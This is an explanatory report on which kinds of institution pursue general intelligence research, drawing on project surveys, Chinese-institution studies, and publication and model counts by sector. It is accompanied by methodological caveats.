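# Who does general intelligence research: universities, nonprofits, technology companies and financial firms

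## The kinds of institution that do AI research

General intelligence research aims to produce, or directly advances, artificial intelligence (AI) that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Universities, government laboratories, nonprofit organisations and technology companies all do this research. Financial firms (banks, hedge funds, trading firms and asset managers) do it too, though outsiders find it hard to measure how much. Which kind of institution does the most depends on whether one counts projects, papers, trained models, computing power or people.

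The kind of institution doing the research affects how the work can be checked or regulated, because most checks apply only to particular institutions. Conditions on public research grants bind university laboratories but not companies that fund their own research. Peer review covers only the work that researchers choose to submit. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) note that university review boards, which vet research on ethical grounds, were developed for human subjects and incremental methods and struggle to keep pace with generative AI. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies own a growing share of the largest AI computing systems and are often less public about their research, so governments may find it harder to track what new models can do.

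### General and narrow intelligence

Most AI research has been narrow. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel used "narrow AI" for programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as playing chess or diagnosing disease, and contrasted it with projects that aim explicitly at general intelligence. A chess program that beats every human player is still narrow because its skill does not carry over to medicine. Wang and Goertzel understand general intelligence as a general-purpose capability, including the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas. Under their definition, a system must have the potential to solve any problem given the right experience, but it does not have to solve every problem.

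Beyond that, there is little agreement. Expert surveys have often asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defines as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It also rejects a definition that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly used, an AI that generates $100 billion, because the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), three of the leading developers, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, each use a definition that suits their own plans. Anyone who sorts institutions by whether they "work on AGI" therefore has to choose a definition or rely on what each institution declares.

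For a long time, a group's stated aim was enough to identify it as doing general intelligence research, because groups with that aim built systems that a speech recognition laboratory, for example, had no reason to build. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction that Wang still updates, lists some of these systems. The Cyc project set out to write down at least a million facts of everyday common sense in a formal language. ACT-R is a cognitive architecture, a program whose parts correspond to a theory of how human memory and decision-making work.

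Large language models removed that difference. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and a single model can translate, write software and answer examination questions. In 2023 a team at Microsoft Research claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in OpenAI's GPT-4 and called it "a significant step towards AGI". The argument that followed was mostly about whether the model's abilities counted as general intelligence, rather than what those abilities were. A company that improves such a model to sell office software now also advances general-purpose AI, whatever its stated aims.

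Wang objects that the media and large companies have led many people to equate "AGI" with "language model" and overlook other approaches. The objection is fair as a point about what intelligence is, but it is less useful for deciding which institutions to watch, because a definition that left out language models would leave out the systems that regulators worry about most. The definition at the head of this section includes both a small group with its own architecture and a declared goal ("aims to produce") and a commercial developer that has declared no such goal ("directly advances"). It excludes a model that only forecasts share prices, so a trading firm does not do general intelligence research merely by using machine learning.

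### What sets the sectors apart

Universities do research largely with public money. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that the US federal government provided the vast majority of university funding for computing research. Researchers' careers depend on publishing their results, which anyone can read, criticise and, with enough equipment, try to repeat.

*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compared academic and company researchers using a sample of papers whose authors had also released code. Preprints written only by academics were about five times as likely to reach full publication as those written only by company researchers. They were also published sooner, in a little under a year on average, compared with about 1.2 years for papers with at least one company author. Company authors submitted to fewer and more prestigious venues and covered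 a narrower range of topics. They put more work into making their code usable by others, adding documentation and examples. Houssard interprets these differences as the result of different rewards, since academics need to publish papers, while companies have other ways to benefit from their research. The sample probably understates the gap in openness because it excludes research that companies never release.

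Technology companies pay for research out of revenue and investors' money, and expect it to serve a product. *The Future of Computing Research* (Boules, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) reported that the time from idea to market had shrunk from years to months, which pushed company research towards quick returns. It also reported that most of the data and computing resources inside companies were closed to academics. Outsiders can test what a company sells or releases, but they need the company's consent or a law requiring access to see anything else, such as the training data or a model still under development.

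Government laboratories answer to an agency that has a mission and a public budget. Governments have more often funded AI research than carried it out, but they have also tested AI systems. From the 1980s, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, originally ARPA) and the National Bureau of Standards held annual tests of speech recognition systems on the same material, and companies and universities from several countries took part.

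Nonprofits vary the most in their funding, which may come from donations, foundation grants or government contracts. The RAND Corporation, where some of the first AI programs ran, was a nonprofit that existed to support the US Air Force. One can therefore tell little from a group's legal form alone about who sets its agenda.

Financial firms fund research from their own earnings and judge it by returns. They have a stronger reason for secrecy than software companies do, because a trading method loses value once rivals learn it. They also offer no product through which outsiders could examine their models. Regulators' powers over banks and markets exist to protect clients and financial stability, not to assess progress in AI. Scientists have moved into trading firms for decades, and their work there seldom becomes public. The sector is even harder to study because the main datasets on AI research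 group financial firms with technology companies under "industry".

Money and people move between all these kinds of institution. Most counts classify a paper by its author's employer, so a professor's paper can be funded by a company and still count as university work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) traced funding instead, and found that industry-funded papers had declined somewhat as a share of the literature since 2020, while other AI researchers engaged with them more. In Houssard's sample, teams that mixed academics and company researchers chose topics much like those of company teams. Companies may steer their partners, or they may pick partners who already share their interests, and the data do not separate these explanations.

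### From the 1950s to the 2010s

Corporate laboratories took part in AI research from the start. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories wrote two papers on chess-playing machines in 1950, and three years later he arranged for two young academics, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, to work with him. The three of them and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM proposed the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that set the field's research agenda. The Rockefeller Foundation contributed $7,500, mainly for the academics' summer salaries, and companies paid their own staff. The National Research Council stresses in its history of the period that no government money funded the workshop. IBM soon became less interested in AI, and an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for it.

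The military then became the main funder of AI research. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic, largely at RAND on a computer that the Air Force had paid for. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), McCarthy and Minsky began in 1957 with a spoken agreement. The director of a military-funded laboratory gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return they supervised some of his graduate students. Funding grew after 1962, when ARPA opened an office for information processing and began to support large groups at MIT, Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon) and Stanford. The agency required no competitive review or specific deliverables, according to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM. For ten or fifteen years, university researchers could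 spend defence money on basic questions about intelligence with little thought of practical use.

Congress then tightened the terms of military funding. The National Research Council dates the change to the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" military use. The Communications of the ACM column cites a 1973 law that barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. In Britain, also in 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote an official report that opposed funding for a unified science of machine intelligence. The column disputes the many accounts that describe a collapse of the whole field in these years. Its evidence is good but limited: membership of the main American special interest group for AI nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978. Funding tightened at a few famous laboratories, most of all for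 research without an immediate application.

Meanwhile, research on narrow problems had begun to succeed. At Stanford, a program called DENDRAL inferred the structure of organic molecules from chemical measurements, and MYCIN helped physicians diagnose blood infections. Each applied hand-written rules to a single domain. Companies bought many of these "expert systems" in the 1980s. DARPA's Strategic Computing Program, a ten-year, $1 billion plan announced in 1983, gave more money to industry than to universities. Its goals included a self-driving land vehicle for the Army and an electronic assistant for pilots. Much of the commercial boom ended badly because many expert systems failed as soon as conditions changed slightly. Ordinary software continued to use the techniques, but the National Research Council judged that none of the resulting systems had shown general human intelligence by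 the end of the 1990s.

A small group outside mainstream AI revived the field's original goal. In about 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, his former employee Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead, although the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997. The book came out in 2006, and a workshop took place the same year. Mainstream AI researchers did not share the group's outlook, so its members founded their own conference in 2008 and a journal in 2009. The group already spanned several kinds of institution. Pei Wang taught at Temple University, while Goertzel listed his affiliation sometimes as a company, Novamente, and sometimes as a research institute.

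The leading work moved into companies because of a different line of research, deep learning, which trains networks of many layers on large amounts of data. Deep learning made rapid progress after 2012, and it needed computing power and data that a few companies had. Firms hired professors, and sometimes entire research groups, in computer vision, speech, language and machine learning. Boules and colleagues noticed that relatively few of these moves were to major research laboratories. Several of the old corporate laboratories, where staff published freely and went to academic conferences, had shrunk or closed. Outsiders had been able to follow the work of Bell Laboratories through its papers. Many of the researchers who left universities in the 2010s went to work closer to products, where their former colleagues could follow their work less easily. By the late 2010s, several large companies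 had taken up the goal of the small community of 2006 and were describing their results as steps towards AGI.

### Terms used in counting models

A notable model is one that Epoch AI, a research organisation with a public database of AI models, singles out for its influence. A model qualifies under the rules in Epoch's *Inclusion* if it meets any one of several tests, such as a state-of-the-art result, more than 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, a high training cost or historical importance. Epoch's staff may also add models at their discretion. (Another Epoch page gives the citation threshold as 1,000, so the label may not mean quite the same thing in every count.) One example is the system in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, which advanced the state of the art in autonomous game-playing. The list is a curated selection of models. Epoch also requires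 reliable documentation that a model exists, so the list excludes models that trading firms build and keep to themselves.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at its release. GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in March 2023, but it would not be if it were released today. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) uses a narrower definition that is easier to apply, counting a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released.

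Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, and believes it was the first model to reach that scale. Many of the values in the database are estimates because developers often do not report the figure.

A model has open weights if its developer lets others download its trained parameters, the numbers set during training. Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, is an example. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so outsiders can study how it was made. Neither kind of release guarantees that people can use the model, because somebody still has to supply the computing infrastructure to run it, as *Beyond Release* (Solaiman et al., 2025) points out.

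## Projects that aim at general intelligence

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies threats to human civilisation, has twice counted the groups that say they are trying to build a general intelligence. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects, most of them in universities or companies. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) used a wider search and found 72 projects across 37 countries. More than half of the 72 were at least partly in private corporations.

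### How the surveys worked

For the 2017 survey, Baum ran keyword searches on the web and went through the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, the proceedings of the AGI conferences and earlier technical reviews of the field. The 2020 survey updated these searches and added suggestions from readers of the first survey, as well as material from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and Crunchbase, a database of companies. It used only public information, and its searches were mainly in English.

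A project qualified if it was working towards AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence (AI that significantly exceeds human intelligence), even if it did not use the term "AGI". It also needed some visible sign of activity in the previous three years, such as a publication, a blog post or a change to its website. A project that publicly disbanded in 2019 therefore still counted as active in 2020. The activity did not have to show technical progress, because a group might keep its research private.

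The authors then read what each project had published and sorted the projects into fixed categories by type of institution, country, size, stated goals, attention to safety, military connections and whether they released their code. They counted a partner institution only if the project formally recognised the partnership. They acknowledge that other researchers could read the same material differently.

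Four of the 72 projects were counted under two types of institution. OpenAI and SingularityNET, an open AI platform led by Ben Goertzel, each counted as both a private corporation and a nonprofit. Soar, a cognitive architecture from the University of Michigan, had a spin-off company. FLOWERS, a French robotics and learning project, was both academic and governmental. The columns below therefore add up to more than the number of projects.

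| Type of institution | The 45 projects of the 2017 survey, recoded | The 70 projects active in 2017, as known in 2020 | The 72 projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Private corporation | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Public corporation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |

A public corporation here is one that sells shares to the public, such as Baidu or Tencent.

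In 2020, 11 of the 15 university projects had put some of their code online, compared with 14 of the 39 projects in private corporations. Most university projects listed the advancement of knowledge as a goal, while most corporate projects that stated a goal listed benefiting humanity. Only 18 of the 72 projects overall had a dedicated effort on AGI safety, and 38 had no identifiable position on safety.

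The United States led 32 projects and China, the next highest, led five. Nine projects had military connections, mostly grants for basic research. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no public evidence that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, though they note that such a programme would probably be secret.

### How the method changed the answer

The number of projects rose by only two between 2017 and 2020, from 70 to 72. The 2017 total was originally reported as 45, but new sources later revealed 25 more projects that had been active that year. Comparing the original total with the 2020 figure would therefore wrongly suggest that the field had grown by more than half.

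The same correction applies to the apparent rise of private companies. The 2017 survey, recoded, contains 11 projects in private corporations, and the 2020 survey contains 39. The wider search accounts for 21 of the 28 extra projects (the step from 11 to 32), and only seven reflect change between 2017 and 2020. Crunchbase, a database of companies, explains much of the difference. It supplied 14 of the 39 projects that were new to the 2020 survey, all of them private corporations. Fitzgerald and colleagues calculate that they would have found 13 new projects instead of 39 if they had used only the 2017 methods.

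The wider search raised the number of university projects only from 20 to 21, and the number then fell to 15 between 2017 and 2020. Universities led eight of the 12 projects from the original survey that had become inactive by 2020. The 2020 survey attributes the decline mainly to project leaders leaving. The head of SNePS, at the State University of New York at Buffalo, retired. The head of DeSTIN, at the University of Tennessee, moved to industry, and the head of a Swedish project called Alice in Wonderland went to work on Animats, another project in the survey.

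The paper concludes that the field changed little between 2017 and 2020. The total number of projects did change little, but universities had a net loss of six projects out of 21, which is a large change for them. A few retirements could account for most of that decline, because a university project often depended on a single professor.

### What the counts leave out

The surveys excluded projects that worked only on deep learning, unless they had the stated goal of building AGI. This was because there were too many deep learning projects to examine individually, and including them all would have shown only that deep learning was popular. Researchers also disagreed about whether the technique could lead to general intelligence.

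This rule excluded some of the best-resourced AI groups in the world. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched seven large companies carefully (Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter) and found no AGI project at any of them. They also left out Google Brain because it focused on narrow AI, although its members had helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. They acknowledged that the picture would be substantially different if AGI could come from deep learning. Counting work that directly advances general-purpose AI would add many of the groups they excluded, most of them in large companies.

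A count of projects also gives every project the same weight. Of the 72 projects, 30 were classed as small, with about five or fewer full-time staff, and some were one person's hobby. Only four were large: DeepMind, OpenAI, and two brain-simulation projects based in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The largest projects had more than 100 full-time staff each, while the 30 small projects together probably had no more than about 150.

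Weighting projects by staff would shrink the share of the start-ups that make up most of the private-corporation total, and raise the share of two companies and two academic projects. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 survey, 37 were in the two smallest of its five size classes. Staff numbers are only a rough guide to what a group can build and, according to the survey, could even be misleading.

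A survey of public information cannot include projects that the public does not know about. The first survey could not have found six projects that were active in 2017, because they launched their websites only later. Some may have kept quiet deliberately, and others may have been slow to publish a website. The second survey estimates that about six more projects were active but not publicly known in 2020. The true number could be higher, because the estimate is based on projects that eventually became public. None of the 72 projects belongs to a well-known bank, hedge fund or trading firm, but neither survey would have found a financial firm that built a general system for its own use and never announced it.

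### Institutions in China

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) took a different approach in *China’s Advanced AI Research* and found many more Chinese institutions. They wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, and drew heavily on Chinese-language sources. They looked for work towards "general AI", meaning broadly capable AI that can act on its own in new circumstances. They avoided the term "AGI" because it suggests a machine that resembles a human mind.

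The authors selected institutions by professional status, accomplishments, published research and declared intent. They covered three lines of research: mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI, and brain-computer interfaces. They named ten institutions in each of the first two as major entities pursuing general AI, and call the list a non-exhaustive starting point. The 20 are listed below, sorted roughly by sector.

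| Sector | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Companies | Baidu Research; Alibaba's DAMO Academy; Tencent AI Lab; Huawei; JD Research Institute; Horizon Robotics |
| State laboratories and institutes | Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence; Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; Pengcheng Lab; Chinese Institute for Brain Research; State Key Laboratory of Brain & Cognitive Science; Shanghai Center for Brain Science and Brain-inspired Intelligence; two bodies of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Institute of Automation and the Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology |
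| Universities | Bohai University; institutes or laboratories at Beijing Normal, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Huazhong universities; a national engineering laboratory under the University of Science and Technology of China |

The evidence for these entries varies in strength. Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for vehicles, ran a "General AI Lab" in California and advertised for researchers to help it build AGI. Huawei signed an agreement with the Institute of Automation in 2021 to build a general AI platform in Wuhan. Bohai University is on the list largely because of one scholar, Liu Kai, who organises AGI conferences in China. The Huazhong institute makes detailed maps of mammalian brains and hopes they will inspire better AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute would probably have left the Huazhong institute out, since its 2020 survey excluded several brain-research programmes as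 basic science.

The best-documented case is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. According to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, it is state-backed, dates from late 2020, and is the only Chinese AI laboratory that openly makes AGI its sole mission. Hannas and colleagues report plans for a staff of 1,000.

The two studies differ considerably on the state's role. Fitzgerald and colleagues found only two projects that were entirely within a government, both in China, while the CSET list includes about eight Chinese state institutions. New institutes explain a little of the difference, but most of it comes from CSET's use of Chinese sources and its looser criteria for inclusion.

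A follow-up study, CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), tested the declarations against published papers. The researchers drew up search terms in Chinese and English for abilities that AI systems lacked, such as common sense and learning from few examples. They ran the terms through academic databases, had experts select the relevant papers, and then searched for more using the author names and funding codes on those papers. This produced 850 papers, nearly all from 2018 to 2022. Of the 20 institutions named in 2022, 17 appeared in the collection, with an average of about 25 papers each, compared with about four for all Chinese institutions.

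The most frequent affiliations were Peking University (153 papers), the Institute of Automation (152), Tsinghua University (139) and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (104). The 12 most prolific institutions were all universities or state institutes, whereas six of the 20 on the earlier list were companies. Even within one country, which sector appears to lead depends on whether declarations or papers are counted. CSET also reports that five institutions in Beijing account for 70 percent of the papers. That figure is probably too high because it adds the institutions' separate totals, so a paper with authors at two of them can count twice.

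The CSET researchers conclude that China's claims to be working towards general AI are genuine. The papers show that Chinese scientists study the relevant problems on a large scale, but are weaker evidence of intent. A scientist can work on computer vision or robot navigation without wanting to build a general intelligence, and only 61 of the papers discussed AGI without addressing one of the specific problems. The researchers acknowledge that outsiders cannot reproduce the selection of papers, because it rested on expert judgement.

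### Declared projects since 2020

No later survey seems to have repeated the 2020 count. The nearest substitute, *Emerging Space Brief* (Burke, 2024) from the investment-data company PitchBook, counted 11 venture capital deals in "AGI research" worldwide in 2021, 23 in 2022, 41 in 2023 and 39 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. These figures show that investors became much more interested in companies described this way. They cannot replace a count of projects, because one company may raise money several times, and universities and state laboratories do not raise venture capital.

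Wang's list of representative AGI projects, last updated in February 2026, includes only projects that clearly aim at AGI, are still very active and have published ample technical detail. The last condition favours academics, and Wang says that it excludes many recent projects. Several university projects from the 2020 survey are still on the list, including ACT-R at Carnegie Mellon and AERA, a system at Reykjavik University that builds models of its own experience. Large language models, which receive most of the world's spending on general-purpose AI, share a single entry, ChatGPT, because Wang considers them similar enough at his level of description to group together.

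The website Keep the Future Human describes OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the leading American developers, as aiming to build AGI. It also lists Anthropic, but notes that the company's chief executive has not explicitly said he wants to build AGI. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said that research into general AI was part of the agreement when Google bought the company. Newer companies have named more ambitious goals. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded with two colleagues in 2024, announced that a safe superintelligence would be its only goal and product.

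*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring other approaches to AGI alongside large models, including embodied AI.

The table gives examples from each sector. It is illustrative, and it omits many newer companies.

| Sector | Examples | Evidence of the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | OpenAI; Google DeepMind | Statements collected by Keep the Future Human |
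| | Alibaba; Tencent | Company statements from 2021, reported by Hannas and colleagues |
| | Safe Superintelligence | Its founding announcement in 2024 |
| State laboratories | Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence; Institute of Automation | Mission statements and research programmes described by Hannas and colleagues |
| Universities | ACT-R (Carnegie Mellon); AERA (Reykjavik) | Wang's list of active projects, 2026 |
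| Nonprofits | OpenCog; Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (Tokyo) | Last recorded by Fitzgerald and colleagues in 2020 |
| Financial firms | None that openly declares the aim for itself | DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, counts here as a technology company |

The evidence is oldest for nonprofits, so the table may include groups that have since stopped work and miss others that have started.

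### How far to trust a stated aim

All these lists depend on what organisations say about themselves, and some have reasons to exaggerate. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 39 groups, mostly small companies, that described themselves as working on AGI but showed little or no sign of doing so. They suggest that some of these groups used the term to attract attention, for instance from search engines. Larger companies also have a financial motive. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025), the developers of very large models have made the imminent arrival of AGI central to their pitch to investors. A company that raises billions of dollars this way may also be spending the money on general-purpose AI, so its claim to be working on AGI could be true, but the claim alone is weak evidence.

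Other organisations avoid the term "AGI". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes it and prefers "powerful AI", which Keep the Future Human treats as equivalent for most people's purposes. A search for "AGI" could miss a developer like Anthropic, even though its models compete directly with OpenAI's. Some groups avoid publicity altogether. The 2020 survey includes Sanctuary AI, a Canadian company that was still officially in "stealth mode" at the time.

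Declared aims can also change faster than the research behind them. The 2020 survey found no AGI project at Alibaba. In June 2021 the company's DAMO Academy announced a trillion-parameter AI model and the goal of making it the world's leading AGI model. Alibaba had probably been working on large models for some time before it linked them to AGI. OpenAI's mission was originally to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Keep the Future Human points out that recent documents commit the company to building AGI itself.

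An organisation's reasons for wanting AGI are even harder to establish. Only three projects in the 2020 survey gave profit as a goal, although 45 were in for-profit companies. The survey counted only explicit statements, so a company that advertised its future AGI as a business product did not count as seeking profit unless it said so. Baum noticed the same pattern in 2017 and presumed that many of the companies did seek profit. Some may not have, since GoodAI, Vicarious and the Ukrainian project WILLIAM explicitly rejected profit as a goal.

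Researchers can check some declarations against other evidence. CSET's comparison with published papers works best for universities and state institutes, which publish a lot. For companies, job advertisements such as those from Horizon Robotics can be more informative, because hiring specialists costs more than adopting a slogan. Fitzgerald and colleagues recommend interviewing people who work on the projects. Interviews might reveal disagreements and private safety work that public statements omit, but only if employees are willing and free to talk.

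## Shares of papers and of models

Universities publish most AI papers, while companies build most of the AI models that attract wide attention. Universities produced 68.1 percent of the 2024 AI publications whose authors' institutions are known, and companies produced 11.5 percent, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Of the 102 notable models released in 2025 that the report lists, companies alone produced 93 and universities alone produced two. In its lists of each year's 100 most-cited AI papers, the number written only by company researchers was 17 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and six in 2024.

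| Sector | AI publications, 2024 | Notable models, 2025 | 100 most-cited papers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 68.1% | 2 | The largest group |
| Industry | 11.5% | 93 | 6 |
| Universities and industry together | No separate category | 5 | A separate category |
| Government | 12.4% | Under "other" | Under "other" |
| Nonprofits | 4.6% | Under "other" | Under "other" |
| Other | 3.3% | 2 | Includes other kinds of collaboration |

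Unlike the lists of declared projects, these counts do not depend on what an organisation says about its aims. But they cover AI in general, so a program that only sorts X-rays can count alongside one that answers questions on any subject.

### AI publications

Stanford HAI takes its publication data from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and uses only publications in English. A program uses each publication's title and abstract to assign it topics from a list of about 15,000 in computer science. It looks for exact matches with the topic names, then for words with related meanings, then removes outliers and adds broader topics. For 2024 this produced about 258,000 AI publications, roughly 41 percent of the computer science publications in the catalogue.

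Most of these publications have little to do with general intelligence. About 118,000 are labelled "computer vision". About 34,000, or about 13 percent of the total, are labelled "generative AI", the listed topic closest to today's general-purpose models, and that topic also includes image generators and other specialised tools. Universities could therefore write two thirds of all AI papers but a much smaller share of those on general-purpose systems.

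The sector shares also leave out every publication whose authors' institutions are unknown. Stanford HAI does not give the size of this group, but 39.3 percent of the 2024 publications had no known country, usually because the institution was missing. If the same papers lack a sector, the shares describe only about 60 percent of the literature. Universities would probably still come first if the missing papers were counted. If companies wrote a quarter of them, more than twice their share of the rest, companies would have about 17 percent of the total and universities at least 41 percent.

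Shares of AI publications differ widely between countries. In the United States, universities produced about 51 percent of AI publications and industry about a quarter. In China, industry produced 18 percent and government institutions 25 percent. Universities' share was between 51 and 55 percent in the United States, China and Europe, so higher shares elsewhere must account for much of the difference from the world figure of 68.1 percent. Most of the largest AI developers are American or Chinese, so the national figures are more useful for comparing companies with universities.

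Joint papers are also hard to count. A paper with three university authors and one company author would add one paper to the industry total if researchers count it once for each sector, a quarter of a paper if they divide it by author, or nothing if they put collaborations in a separate category. Stanford HAI's publication shares add up to 100 percent with no category for collaborations, so Stanford HAI must assign or divide joint papers somehow, and a different rule would give different shares.

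Finally, OpenAlex sometimes infers an author's institution from their other recent publications, so a professor who has just joined a company may still count as a university author. The effect is probably small in a total of 258,000 papers, but it overstates the universities' share because more researchers are moving to companies than leaving them.

### Notable models

The model figures come from Epoch AI's list of notable models, and the total for a given year changes as Epoch AI adds models. An earlier version of Stanford HAI's chapter used a copy of the list from 12 February 2026 and counted 95 notable models for 2025, with 87 from industry, one from academia, five from collaborations and two from others. The current version uses a copy from 22 April and counts two academic models. A change of one or two university models is too small to mean much. Industry's share is fairly stable, at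 about 91 percent in both versions.

The selection may favour companies, because Epoch AI looks specifically for high-profile models from leading industry laboratories, as well as searching highly cited papers and histories of the field. Few university models have enough users, or cost enough to develop, to qualify on those grounds. They can also qualify through citations, but models released in 2025 have had little time to be cited, so some university models from that year may be added later. Epoch AI would have to add more than 30 of them, and no company models, to raise the universities' share to a quarter.

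The way Epoch AI assigns models to sectors matters more for universities than for companies. Only two notable models worldwide count as academic in 2025, but Stanford HAI's chart of notable models by organisation gives three institutions eight credits between them: four for Tsinghua University, three for the University of Illinois and one for a research institute of the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen.

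A 2024 edition of Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* gives a rule that explains most of the difference. A model counts as an industry–academia collaboration only if at least 30 percent of its authors come from each side. The paper with three university authors and one company author would count as purely academic, because only 25 percent of its authors are from the company. If the proportions were reversed, the model would count as industry. The chart by organisation has no such threshold, so it can credit a university with a model that the sector chart places under industry.

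The published totals fit this explanation. Only two models are classified as academic, so at least two of Tsinghua's four had substantial authorship from outside universities. Universities have eight credits, but there are only seven academic or collaborative models (two academic and five collaborations). At least one credit must belong to a model that two of the universities share, or to one that Epoch AI placed under industry or "other". The gap was wider in the February version, which had nine university credits and only six academic or collaborative models. The totals alone don't show how Epoch AI classified each of Tsinghua's models.

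Universities produced about 2 percent of the notable models of 2025 on their own and contributed to at least 7 percent. Companies dominate on either figure, but the difference matters because the sector chart alone would suggest that university researchers hardly take part in building leading models.

In the same chart, nine of the 20 organisations with the most notable models between 2014 and 2025 were universities, led by Stanford and Tsinghua with 26 each. In 2025 alone, only the three institutions above were among the top 20. Google had 193 models over the whole period, more than seven times as many as any university.

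### The most-cited papers

Stanford HAI's list of influential papers consists of the 100 AI publications from each year with the most citations in OpenAlex. The list for a past year can change as citations accumulate, and papers from 2024 have had the least time to collect them. A paper counts under industry only if all its authors work for companies. Papers written jointly by company and university authors have their own category.

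Only six of the top 100 papers from 2024 were industry papers, yet Google alone contributed to seven, Microsoft and Tencent to five each, Amazon to four and Baidu to three. These five companies therefore appeared 24 times on the list. Some of them may have contributed to the same papers, but many of their papers must have had university or government co-authors.

The fall from 19 industry papers in 2022 to six in 2024 therefore does not measure how far company participation fell. Company researchers may have written more of their best papers with academics, or companies may have stopped publishing some of their best work, and either change would lower the industry count. Part of the fall may also be chance, since the numbers are small and a few heavily cited papers can alter them.

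The list is a poor guide to which companies lead in building models. OpenAI had 20 notable models in 2025, more than any other organisation, and Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek had 16 between them, but none of the four is among the 15 organisations that Stanford HAI charts for highly cited papers. A company can have a large effect on the field through products and downloadable models while publishing few highly cited papers.

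### Citations and novelty by type of team

Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) made a more detailed comparison in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*. They collected hundreds of thousands of papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020 and used the authors' employers to classify each paper as the work of an academic, company or mixed team. They then measured how often later papers cited each one and how unusual its references were.

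Among papers published in 2015, those from company teams were about 74 percent more likely than those from academic teams to be in the most-cited tenth after five years. Company papers also scored 42 percent higher on an index of disruption, which rises when later papers cite a work without citing the older work it drew on. In a separate set of 173 well-known language and vision models, company teams produced 25 state-of-the-art models in 2022 and academic teams produced two.

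In 2020 the median novelty score of academic papers was 2.8 times that of company papers. A paper scores high on this measure if it cites sources that are rarely cited together. One of the highly novel papers applied Bayesian statistics and neural networks to chest X-rays with uncertain labels, which suggests that a paper can score well by bringing known methods to a new field. The difference in scores supports the view that academics explore a wider range of combinations, but it is weak evidence about who has the most important new ideas, especially about general intelligence.

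The teams also differed in ways that could have produced these results. Mixed teams were larger, for instance, and papers with more authors tended to receive more citations. Liang and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model of the logarithm of a paper's citations after three years, using about 149,000 papers and controlling for team size, the authors' experience and citation records, the year and the subfield. The estimated effects were 0.156 for mixed teams, 0.014 for company teams and −0.170 for academic teams. If the logarithm is natural, company papers received about 20 percent more citations than otherwise similar academic papers, and mixed papers about 15 percent more than company papers.

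The authors' estimates show that the advantage of mixed teams becomes smaller after these adjustments, although they write at one point that it disappears. Academic teams remained ahead on novelty after similar adjustments, with mixed teams second and company teams last.

Liang and colleagues compared mixed teams by their leaders, defined as a paper's first and last authors. When both leaders worked for companies, the paper tended to have more citations and less novelty, much like a paper from a company team. When both were academics, the pattern was closer to that of academic teams. In 1,277 of the 29,131 mixed papers, at least one leader had both kinds of employer. The researchers counted these leaders as academics and found consistent results when they excluded the papers.

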